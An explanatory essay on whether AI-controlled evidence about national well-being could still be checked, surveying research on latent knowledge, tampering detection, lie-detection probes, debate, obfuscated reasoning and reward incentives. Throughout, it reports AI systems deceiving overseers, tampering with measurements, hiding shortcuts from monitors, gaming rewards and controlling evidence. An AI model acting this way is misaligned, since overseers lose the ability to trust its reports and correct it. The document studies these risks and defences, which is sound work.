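If two AI auditors each missed 10% of false figures and their errors were independent, only 1% of false figures would get past both. Using one method, Gorbett's team found an average correlation of 0.36 between related models and 0.26 between unrelated ones. At those correlations, 4.2% and 3.3% would get past both. Halving each auditor's error rate would help more than switching from related to unrelated models, cutting the share that both miss to 2.0% even at the higher correlation.

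A survey run by people who don't use any of this software can add more information than several extra models. Suppose it is as accurate as one of the ten observers above and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Combining it with them, using the best weights, would raise the total from the equivalent of 1.2 independent observers to 2.2, so the survey would add nearly as much information as all ten observers provide together.

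### Cheaper checks

AI can also make official figures easier to check. Software could now search decades of tables for contradictions like the one in the Soviet figures on child deaths. APDU lists finding and correcting data errors among the uses of AI for statistics. The Demographic and Health Surveys program is developing a tool that lets anyone ask questions about its data in plain language, so a journalist could test a minister's claim without a statistician's help. Cavallo had to write his own software to follow Argentine supermarket prices, and many more people could do something similar with AI's help. These checks still need data that the government doesn't control, which better software can't supply.

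Some checks can find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A statistical office could test the software that codes its survey answers the same way, by asking in separate sessions whether an answer describes paid work and whether it describes unpaid work. But this check catches only contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently treated every unpaid carer as an employee.

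## If an AI controlled the evidence, could people still learn the truth from it?

Checking official claims requires evidence that the party being judged can't alter, such as supermarket prices, a row of graves or a foreign survey. Suppose the AI systems in the imagined country could alter all of these. They write the clinic records, process the satellite images and help residents draft their messages to one another. People might still be able to get the truth from the systems themselves, because a system probably has to work out what is really happening before it can fake a convincing report.

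### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that the diamond's owner doesn't know how to operate. The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video the owner would like.

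Suppose two sequences of actions both end with a video of the diamond on its pedestal. In one, the system stops the thief, and in the other, the thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake. The owner can't follow them and the videos look the same, so she would approve either.

She could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but unsafe to rely on, because a capable enough system might get around them all. They would prefer to question the system. It must have represented the theft in its calculations to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond afterward. This is latent knowledge, information that affects the system's predictions but doesn't appear in the video. To extract it, developers would add a "reporter", a part that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

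Developers need known answers to train the reporter, so they use cases simple enough for people to be certain. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
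|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tampers with the camera | Diamond, but people can see the trick | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers in a way no person could notice | Diamond | No | Yes |

The owner needs help only with the cases in the last row, but nobody can put those cases in the training data because people would label them wrongly.

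### Why more examples don't separate them

Adding a million more cases that people can check wouldn't help training choose between the two reporters, the translator and the simulator, because training corrects mistakes and neither reporter makes any on those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. The odds of getting the translator may be worse than that, because people make mistakes. If a trick fools the people who label 20 of 10,000 examples, training will penalise the translator 20 times for being right and won't penalise the simulator at all.

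Christiano and colleagues considered better examples, in which a trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool other people and then reveal what really happened. A reporter that copied ordinary viewers' beliefs would fail this test. But a reporter could pass by predicting the beliefs of someone who had thought of every trick a human could invent, and it would still miss tricks that no human could invent.

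The next proposal is for honest AI assistants to teach people as much as possible. People could then label more cases, but the system might have learned things that take far more computing power to explain than to learn, and a human simulator would still fail on those. Finally, people could adopt the system's own picture of the world, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People would then have no obvious way to read the answer from it.

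These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so they haven't shown that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Translation might be easier to learn, since the system has already worked out what happened, but nobody has found a way to guarantee that a system will learn it. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

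### From the vault to a well-being report

Suppose auditors in the imagined country visit 500 villages, talk to residents in private and find out where life has really improved. They use the results to train a reporter, and it gets all 500 right. They then ask it about the rest of the country, where the official report puts satisfaction at 8.0. A direct translator would tell them what the system has worked out about people's lives there, while a human simulator would tell them what auditors would conclude from reading the official report. The auditors can't tell from the reporter's perfect record which kind they have, because either kind would have got all 500 villages right.

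Whether someone's life is going well is also a harder question than whether a diamond is in a room, and Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to straightforward questions like the one about the diamond. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about whether her life has improved. A direct translator could still report whether anyone changed her survey answer, or whether her adviser hid her friends' good news. Honest answers would rule out several explanations of the country's rise from 6.5 to 8.0, but people would have to judge the rest for themselves.

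A well-being survey also differs from the vault in its sensors. A person who walks into the vault to look is one more sensor. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates that person and writes their report. A well-being survey gets nearly all its information from residents, and an adviser can influence what they report without incapacitating anyone.

### An early test of tampering detection

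Measurement tampering means changing what sensors or records show instead of changing the world. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets on which researchers can test tampering detectors.

One set, modeled on the vault example, consists of short computer programs that describe a protector and a robber acting on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. Roger's team trained a language model to predict these measurements, then tried to find out from its internal activity whether the diamond was really there. They could be sure of the answer only for a set of easy programs without tampering. Among the harder programs used for training, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was there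 in 40% of cases, while in another 10% all three were positive but the diamond was missing. So the diamond was missing in one in five of the cases where all three measurements were positive.

A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Four methods scored higher than the simple ones on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on the true answers.

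For another set, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. In these stories, an auditor checks the profit on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by analysing transactions. The best detector learned from cases in which such measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests tampering that only partly worked. It beat the simple methods but was far from perfect. The simple methods did better than the new ones on a more realistic task, which was to tell correct computer code from code that merely passed its tests.

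Roger and colleagues inserted the discrepancies by hand, and no AI had learned to tamper. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

### Lie detectors, confessions and debates

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, looked for signs of lying inside a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3, by training simple detectors on its internal activity. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat responses were wrongly flagged, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this too weak to be a robust defence. One difficulty is that most alarms can be false if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 statements are deceptive, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 1,094 alarms, and fewer than one in ten will be genuine.

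Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models. It found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, which is where people most need a detector.

Another approach is to ask the model for a confession. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), from OpenAI, had a model answer a question and then report whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting misbehaviour didn't lower the model's reward. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is encouraging, but during training someone or something has to judge which confessions are honest. Where that judge can't check,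 the model could again learn to be either a translator, which reports what it knows, or a simulator, which reports what the judge would believe.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the judges could rely on software that marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. A judge of the national well-being report would have no such check if the debaters' own system had written all the records. A Google DeepMind study that year found mixed results when debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Christiano and colleagues argue that even a perfectly working debate might not reveal everything a system has learned.

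### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Many AI systems now work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them easier to supervise. OpenAI found that monitors do far better when they can read this reasoning than when they see only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But this helps only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

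An accident at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can stop revealing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

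If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less often. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which may have become more common with training. The run with the penalty was also small and not part of any released model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Still, a hospital that punished nurses for reporting mistakes should expect fewer reports, and a ministry that penalised its AI system for writing that the satisfaction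 figures looked inflated should expect fewer such warnings.

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had already advised against strong penalties on reasoning, after finding that they can lead a model to hide its intent and still misbehave. But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained only to produce safe-looking answers can start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Two changes to the training reduced the effect.

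Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive behind results like these. Let S be the reward for finishing a task by breaking a rule, H the average reward for keeping to the rule, p the chance that a monitor detects the violation and L the penalty. Training favours breaking the rule whenever

S − pL > H

Suppose S is 10, H is 4 and L is 30. If a monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1, less than the 4 from obeying. If further training makes violations harder to detect and the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rule is worth 7, so the training has made the system less safe. Baum accepts that better monitors help but expects them to lead to a contest that people would have to win every time.

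### Could anything inside a controlled world reveal the control?

All these methods assume that people can at least trust what they see of the results. A sceptic can take that away too, by supposing that the AI system also controls the lie detector, the researchers' screens and the news:

1. People learn about the world only through channels such as instruments, records, other people and their own senses.
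2. A system with complete control decides what every channel delivers.
3. It could deliver exactly what people would observe if all were well.
4. So nothing they observe can show them which situation they are in.

If an AI controlled all the evidence and made it look just as it would without the control, every observation would be equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. Even a thousand reassuring observations would leave people as unsure as before about whether they were being deceived. Descartes worried in 1641 about a demon that deceived him in this way, and people in Nozick's experience machine would be in the same position.

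This argument is hard to fault if the AI has complete control over the evidence. But it gives no reason to think that anyone lives in such a world, and the main replies are that a real system would not have so much control or could not use it so perfectly.

Control over evidence is rarely total, and it takes time to acquire. Christiano once argued that making sensors show a good world is much easier than making the world good. But in the 2019 discussion of his essay, he wrote that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors would pass through stages that left hints a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this kind of detection to stop working eventually, but quite late.

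If an AI system controlling the evidence would sometimes slip visibly, then a long period without slips is evidence that no such system exists. Suppose a controlling system has a 20% chance of slipping each year, and that without one people would never see a slip. The chance of ten years without a slip is then 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, under control and 100% otherwise, so such a decade is about nine times as likely without control. But if the system's chance of slipping halves every year as it improves, the chance of ten years without a slip under control is 65%. The ratio is then only about 1.5, and another century of waiting would hardly raise it. The reply therefore assumes that a controlling system would keep slipping, and that people would recognise a slip and be free to tell others.

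A second difficulty for a deceptive AI system is that its lies have to agree with one another. If it hides 1,000 deaths, it also has to falsify the related pension, burial and school records. Ten sets of records make 45 pairs that somebody could compare, and twenty make 190. Human forgers often fail to keep their records consistent, but a capable AI system might succeed by inventing one population and generating all twenty sets from it, including ordinary clerical errors. Consistency is a good test only if lying consistently is much harder than telling the truth. That is most likely where the records have to match something the system can't rewrite, such as people's memories. For example, an AI adviser might persuade a widow not to talk about her husband's death, but it would struggle to persuade her that he is alive.

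Separate AI systems might also expose each other's false claims. In the same 2019 discussion, Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. The Japanese systems could then check the others' claims. This assumes that they have access to evidence the others don't control, and that they don't share the others' errors, though models from different companies often make the same ones. They would also need a reason to report what they found, since many of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat instead of reporting the faulty test.

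If another country's AI accused the AI controlling the evidence of fraud, people would have to decide which to believe. A hostile country's AI might allege fraud whether or not there was any, so its allegation alone would be almost useless as evidence. The allegation would be more useful if it included details people could check. If it named a town whose clinic had closed, for example, someone could go there and see, provided the accused AI didn't also control access to the town.

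## Which measures and procedures would be hardest to fool?

People can choose measures and procedures in advance that would make a false report of flourishing hard to produce, instead of waiting for a rival AI to accuse the one that controls their evidence. Economists and AI researchers have proposed many, but hardly anyone has tested them against a capable AI system. The case for most of them rests on theory and on experience with people who cheat.

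### Hidden and rotating measures

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would have to learn all of it. A government could likewise keep secret which indicators of flourishing will count in a given year.

Published formulas invite gaming. U.S. News ranks American law schools by a formula that in 2013 gave 25% of the weight to selectivity and 20% to graduates' success in finding jobs. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise its median test score, and created jobs for their own graduates. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when hiding the weights would help. In its model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, workers put too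 much effort into the one they find easy. If a coin toss decides which task pays more, and the worker doesn't know the result beforehand, a cautious worker does some of both. The employer has to pay extra to make up for the uncertainty, so secrecy is worthwhile only in some circumstances.

An AI system may not be cautious in this sense. For example, one might have ten units of effort to divide between health and friendship. Each unit adds 2 points to the health score or 1 point to the friendship score, and a coin toss at the end of the year determines which score counts.

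| Effort on health | Effort on friendship | Score if health counts | Score if friendship counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

A system that maximises its average score ignores friendship, just as it would if it knew that only health counted. Ederer and colleagues find the same weakness with people, for whom a hidden scheme does worse than a public one if the worker isn't risk-averse enough. If designers rewarded the logarithm of the score, the system would become cautious and split its effort evenly. But they could get the same split without secrecy by publishing a rule that multiplies the two scores.

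Secrecy is more useful against faking, because an AI system that doesn't know which indicators people will look at has to falsify nearly all of them. Suppose a statistical office publishes a list of 100 indicators and picks five at random to check after each year ends. If the system has falsified 90 of the 100, there is a 58% chance that all five are false in a given year, but only a 7% chance that this happens five years running. The system could rig a draw made by its own software, so the office would do better to draw numbered balls from a drum in public.

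Hiding the measures from an AI usually means hiding them from citizens too, and a minister who chooses indicators in secret can choose flattering ones. Publishing a list of candidate measures and drawing from it at random in public avoids most of that problem. A successful pilot still wouldn't prove much, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything, as *Embedded Agency* points out.

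### Indicators with different causes

Adding indicators makes a measure harder to fool only if no single trick can improve them all. A drug that lifted people's mood would raise both reported happiness and reported meaning, but it wouldn't pay their overdue bills. A cash bonus would pay the bills, but it wouldn't get friends to visit people in the hospital. Faking all of these indicators would take several tricks, while a real improvement in people's lives would probably affect most of them.

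The number of indicators needed to deter faking depends on how much it costs to fake each one compared with making life better. If faking each indicator costs $10 million and making life better costs $100 million, faking is cheaper with fewer than ten indicators. A capable AI might fake each one for $1 million, which would raise the number needed to a hundred. AI could also make real improvements cheaper, and nobody knows which cost will fall faster.

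Anything left unmeasured is likely to suffer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Such pay makes teachers work harder, but it also directs their attention, so they may drill basic skills instead of encouraging curiosity. The harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the case for rewarding the part that is easy to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when good measures exist. Some businesses seem to behave this way, giving no incentive pay to managers of the outlets they own, while franchisees running identical outlets have strong financial incentives.

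Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A country could do the same with its AI systems, rewarding the one that schedules clinic appointments for short waiting times and leaving the one that talks to the bereaved unscored. Prohibitions can also replace some incentives, such as a rule that no adviser may discuss the well-being survey. Leaving an AI system unscored would be harder than paying a person a fixed wage, because developers have to train the system on something, and if they use users' approval, that approval is itself a score.

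### Records sealed before the AI arrives

A record made before an AI system existed can't contain that system's influence. Before introducing AI advisers, a country could interview a few thousand residents at length about how they live and what they want, and ask them to rate the life of an invented person. It could keep paper copies of the answers in several countries and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changed an answer, the file would no longer match its published code.

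Ruth could then listen to herself, five years younger, saying that she wanted a husband who talked to her. She might decide that her old standards were right, or that she had been naive. If her adviser had spent the evening before preparing her for the recording, researchers couldn't put much trust in her verdict. Sealing the recording would keep anyone from altering it, but an adviser could still influence how she compared it with the present. So researchers would also need some people to listen to their recordings after several months without an adviser.

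More than a billion people already use AI, so many countries can no longer measure flourishing in a population unaffected by it. They can still take new measurements before each new generation of AI systems is released.

### Pursuing a measure less hard

People could limit how hard anyone pursues the measure instead of improving it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation as a way to do this. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a collection of actions that people broadly trust, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

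Suppose officials have drafted 10,000 policies over the years. One gets the highest score because it would frighten residents into rating their lives at 10, but it would also do 100 points of harm that the score doesn't record. The others would do no hidden harm.

| Where the system picks from | Chance of the harmful policy | Average hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| The top policy only | Certain | 100 |
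| The top 10 (q = 0.001) | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| The top 1,000 (q = 0.1) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| All 10,000 (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

A quantiliser can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as a random draw from the whole collection would. If hidden harm averages k across the collection, and no policy has hidden benefits, the true result of the quantiliser's choice is therefore on average at least

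average score of the top fraction − k/q

This works without anyone identifying the harmful policy. But the guarantee weakens if the score can underrate some policies, and disappears if there is no limit to how much it can underrate them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that a few low-scoring actions with large unrecorded benefits could then cancel out terrible hidden harm among the high-scoring ones, so the average over the whole collection would look harmless. Well-being surveys probably underrate some policies, such as those that mostly help small children.

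Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot got its score for leaning forward, and a system that maximised the score leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. On the hopping task they also clearly beat a system that imitated the human demonstrations, but only with q at 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

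Low risks also add up. A ministry that made 1,000 choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one. The collection has to be trustworthy too, and once AI systems draft most policies, picking at random from recent drafts may no longer be safe. Choosing q is also difficult because, as in the earlier power-law example, the scores alone don't show where to stop.

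*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimisation because it would probably make a system worse at everything, including the things people want from it. The paper favours rewarding each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, and ignoring what happens much later. An adviser trained this way would have no incentive to spend six months lowering Ruth's expectations to get a high rating at the end. The paper cites experiments in which this method stopped language models from learning cheats that take several steps. The method wouldn't stop flattery that works at once, and it depends on overseers who can recognise a bad step.

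### Taking the service away

A trial that gives people an AI adviser shows what happens when they start using one. To learn what happens when people stop, researchers can take the adviser away from a random group of those who already rely on it. When 625 ChatGPT users agreed to such a trial, those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. Ruan and colleagues say this kind of research needs groups that go entirely without AI.

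The trial needn't be large. With 200 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by 2 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points, easily small enough to show whether the adviser's daily influence caused all of the imagined country's 1.5-point rise. But the trial has to be long, because an early fall in satisfaction may only be withdrawal, like the misery people often feel when they first give up cigarettes. If satisfaction falls when the adviser is removed and recovers within a few months, people were probably dependent on it. If satisfaction stays low while debts and untreated illnesses pile up, they have probably lost something useful.

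An AI system could defeat the trial by making itself painful to give up, or by teaching people standards that last after it is gone. It could also treat people differently if it knew who was about to lose access, so researchers should draw the names at random on paper and tell nobody until the day access ends.

If one person stops using an AI adviser, their friends and colleagues still use it. Withholding it from whole towns would avoid this problem. Towns that refuse AI make a poor comparison because they probably already differed from the others, so it is better to introduce the service to towns in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Ruan and colleagues suggest something similar for a company with about 2,000 affected jobs. The company would measure how workers were doing, then introduce AI one unit at a time over twelve months. In their invented example,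 output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system before extending it, despite the profit.

A gap between towns that have the service and towns still waiting for it can arise because the first group improved or because the second got worse. An AI that also manages the national budget could make its own towns look good by neglecting the others. Researchers could detect this if they had sealed earlier records from every town, because they would see that the waiting towns had got worse. The method stops working once the last town has the service, because there is nothing left to compare. A country that wanted a permanent check would have to ask a few towns to take turns going without the service.

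### Leaving, returning and judging again

If people can easily leave an AI service and come back whenever they like, their choices are some evidence of its value. Ruan treats the ability to leave as a minimum requirement and holds that no other benefit can make up for its absence. Laukkonen and colleagues want whole communities to be able to abandon a system, or copy it and change its values.

The fact that people stay is weak evidence, because people tend to keep what they already have, as the students did with their mugs and chocolate bars. Stopping the service for everyone for one month a year, then restarting it only for those who ask, would be more informative. If 95% asked straight away, the result would still be hard to interpret, because people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. But if many didn't ask for it back, the high satisfaction they had reported while using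 it would look doubtful.

People also need to know what kind of adviser they are returning to. After the month off, someone other than the adviser could tell each user how it had tried to influence them, then ask them to judge both the adviser and their lives again. If the adviser wrote this account, it could bury the important facts in 60 pages. Ruth might give a lower rating for a while because she is angry that it misled her, so researchers should ask her again three months later. Even then, she might approve of everything the adviser did if it had changed her values.

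### Citizens' panels and rival auditors

Citizens chosen by lot for a panel have no career to protect and are hard to bribe in advance. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend such panels and describe a related early exercise in which about a thousand Americans helped write principles for a language model from Anthropic. The resulting model was less biased in several respects and did equally well on standard tests. Participants could say from home how an AI should behave, but finding out whether an AI has misreported how a country is doing takes people who can inspect paper records and visit households.

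The members of a 50-person panel already know a good deal between them. If one resident in ten has seen something seriously wrong, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one member has. If only one in a hundred has, the chance is 39%, so the panel would need its own investigators to find problems that few residents have seen. An AI system could mislead the members if they used it to summarise the evidence, and the investigators if they relied on it to decide whom to visit. Both would work more slowly without it, but their findings would be more trustworthy.

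Auditors have more expertise than citizens but worse incentives, since whoever chooses and pays them may prefer not to hear bad news. Laukkonen and colleagues favour competing private auditors licensed by the government. Paying auditors for each failure they find would make them search harder, but the number of failures found would become another measure to game, because ten trivial faults are easier to find than one serious fraud.

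Two rival auditors can compare their findings to estimate how many false records both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 false records, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor has caught half of what the first caught, so it probably catches about half of all false records, which would put the total at about 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. If both auditors use the same AI model, they will tend to catch and miss the same records, and the number remaining could be much higher than this estimate.

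### Making flourishing the target

Two proposals from 2026 would make flourishing an explicit goal for AI, which raises the question of what happens when a system games the goal itself. *Optimising for Flourishing*, by Ruan and colleagues, writes an AI system's objective as

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is a measure of flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β should approach 1. The paper also proposes judging projects by their "return on flourishing", the change in F divided by the cost.

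Because that ratio divides by cost, it could favour influencing people's answers over improving their lives, which is often more expensive. A clinic that costs 100 and raises F by 5 has a return of 0.05, while a stream of cheering messages that costs 1 and raises F by 0.2 has a return of 0.2, four times as high. Ruan and colleagues add safeguards: no dimension of flourishing may fall below an agreed minimum, no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up under other measures and weights. The messages might pass the first two tests, and they would fail the third only if they couldn't influence some of the other measures.

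In a companion paper, Ruan argues that people will game such metrics if the metrics become targets without safeguards. He recommends rotating indicators under independent control, hostile audits and evidence in people's own words, and says that nobody should use the theory directly as a single reward for an AI model. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with an equation in which flourishing becomes the dominant term, though the equation may be meant as a distant aim. *Optimising for Flourishing* itself says that its measure isn't a ready-made reward function and that no field trial has tested it.

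*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, argues that no single reward signal can capture flourishing, yet it also calls for researchers to turn flourishing into metrics that machines can use, including quick ones that predict how people will fare years later. It suggests checking whether an AI's help leaves people able to do the task by themselves, which looks fairly hard to fake because an examiner can take the AI away and watch. The paper also claims that systems that admit uncertainty are less prone to reward hacking, but it reports no experiment showing this.

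Its main protection is variety, because if many communities choose their own values and AI providers, there is no single metric for one system to capture. But providers that compete for customers share a metric, which is whether customers choose them. In the earlier experiment with three versions of a chatbot, most people chose the flattering one.

### Privacy and the people who go without

The most informative records are also the most intimate. Nobody can judge Ruth's 8 without knowing what her adviser told her about her marriage, but a system that obtained her sealed interview could use the hopes she described there to influence her. She could keep the only key to her conversations and decide whether to show them to an investigator. Some people would refuse, perhaps including those with the most to hide from a spouse, so the sample would be less representative. That seems better than forcing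 everyone to hand over such records, which would give the government a powerful means of control.

Withdrawing an AI service does more harm the better the service is. It would be wrong to take away an AI that detects cancer just to see how many people die, and doctors can instead evaluate it by comparing its diagnoses with later biopsies. Withdrawing an AI that gives marriage advice is easier to justify, because a volunteer who loses it for six months can still see a doctor, and the trial can stop early if people are clearly suffering. Residents of towns that wait for the service lose more than volunteers do, because nobody asks each of them for consent. Choosing the towns by lottery is at least fair, and the delay does little harm if the country couldn't have supplied every town at once anyway.

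### Running the checks

Suppose the government of the imagined country, where satisfaction has risen from 6.5 to 8.0, agrees to three checks. Researchers withdraw the adviser from 200 volunteers for six months. Foreign interviewers play residents their own sealed recordings and ask them to compare their lives then and now. A citizens' panel picks homes by lot and sends investigators to look for unpaid debts and untreated illness.

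Each check has an 80% chance of a good result if life has really improved and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. These figures are invented, and real checks could be better or worse. An observer who starts with even odds, and sees three good results from independent checks, should multiply the ratios:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are now 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If one check had failed, it would have divided the odds by 4 instead of multiplying them by 4, leaving 4 to 1, or 80%.

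Now suppose one AI system picked the volunteers, translated the interviews and gave the investigators their addresses. The three results may then count as only one piece of evidence. At best, they give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the system would have produced good results whatever the truth, the odds stay even.

The observer may not know which of these situations holds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has rigged all three checks to succeed regardless. If life has improved, the chance of three good results is

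0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 ≈ 0.56

and if it hasn't, the chance is

0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 ≈ 0.11

The ratio falls from 64 to about 5, and the probability that life has improved falls from 98% to 84%. A fourth good result, open to the same rigging, would lower that probability slightly, to 82%, because a rigged system would produce an unbroken run of good results. Evidence that the checks are separate would be much more useful. If it cut the chance of rigging from 10% to 1%, the original three results would give a probability of about 97%.
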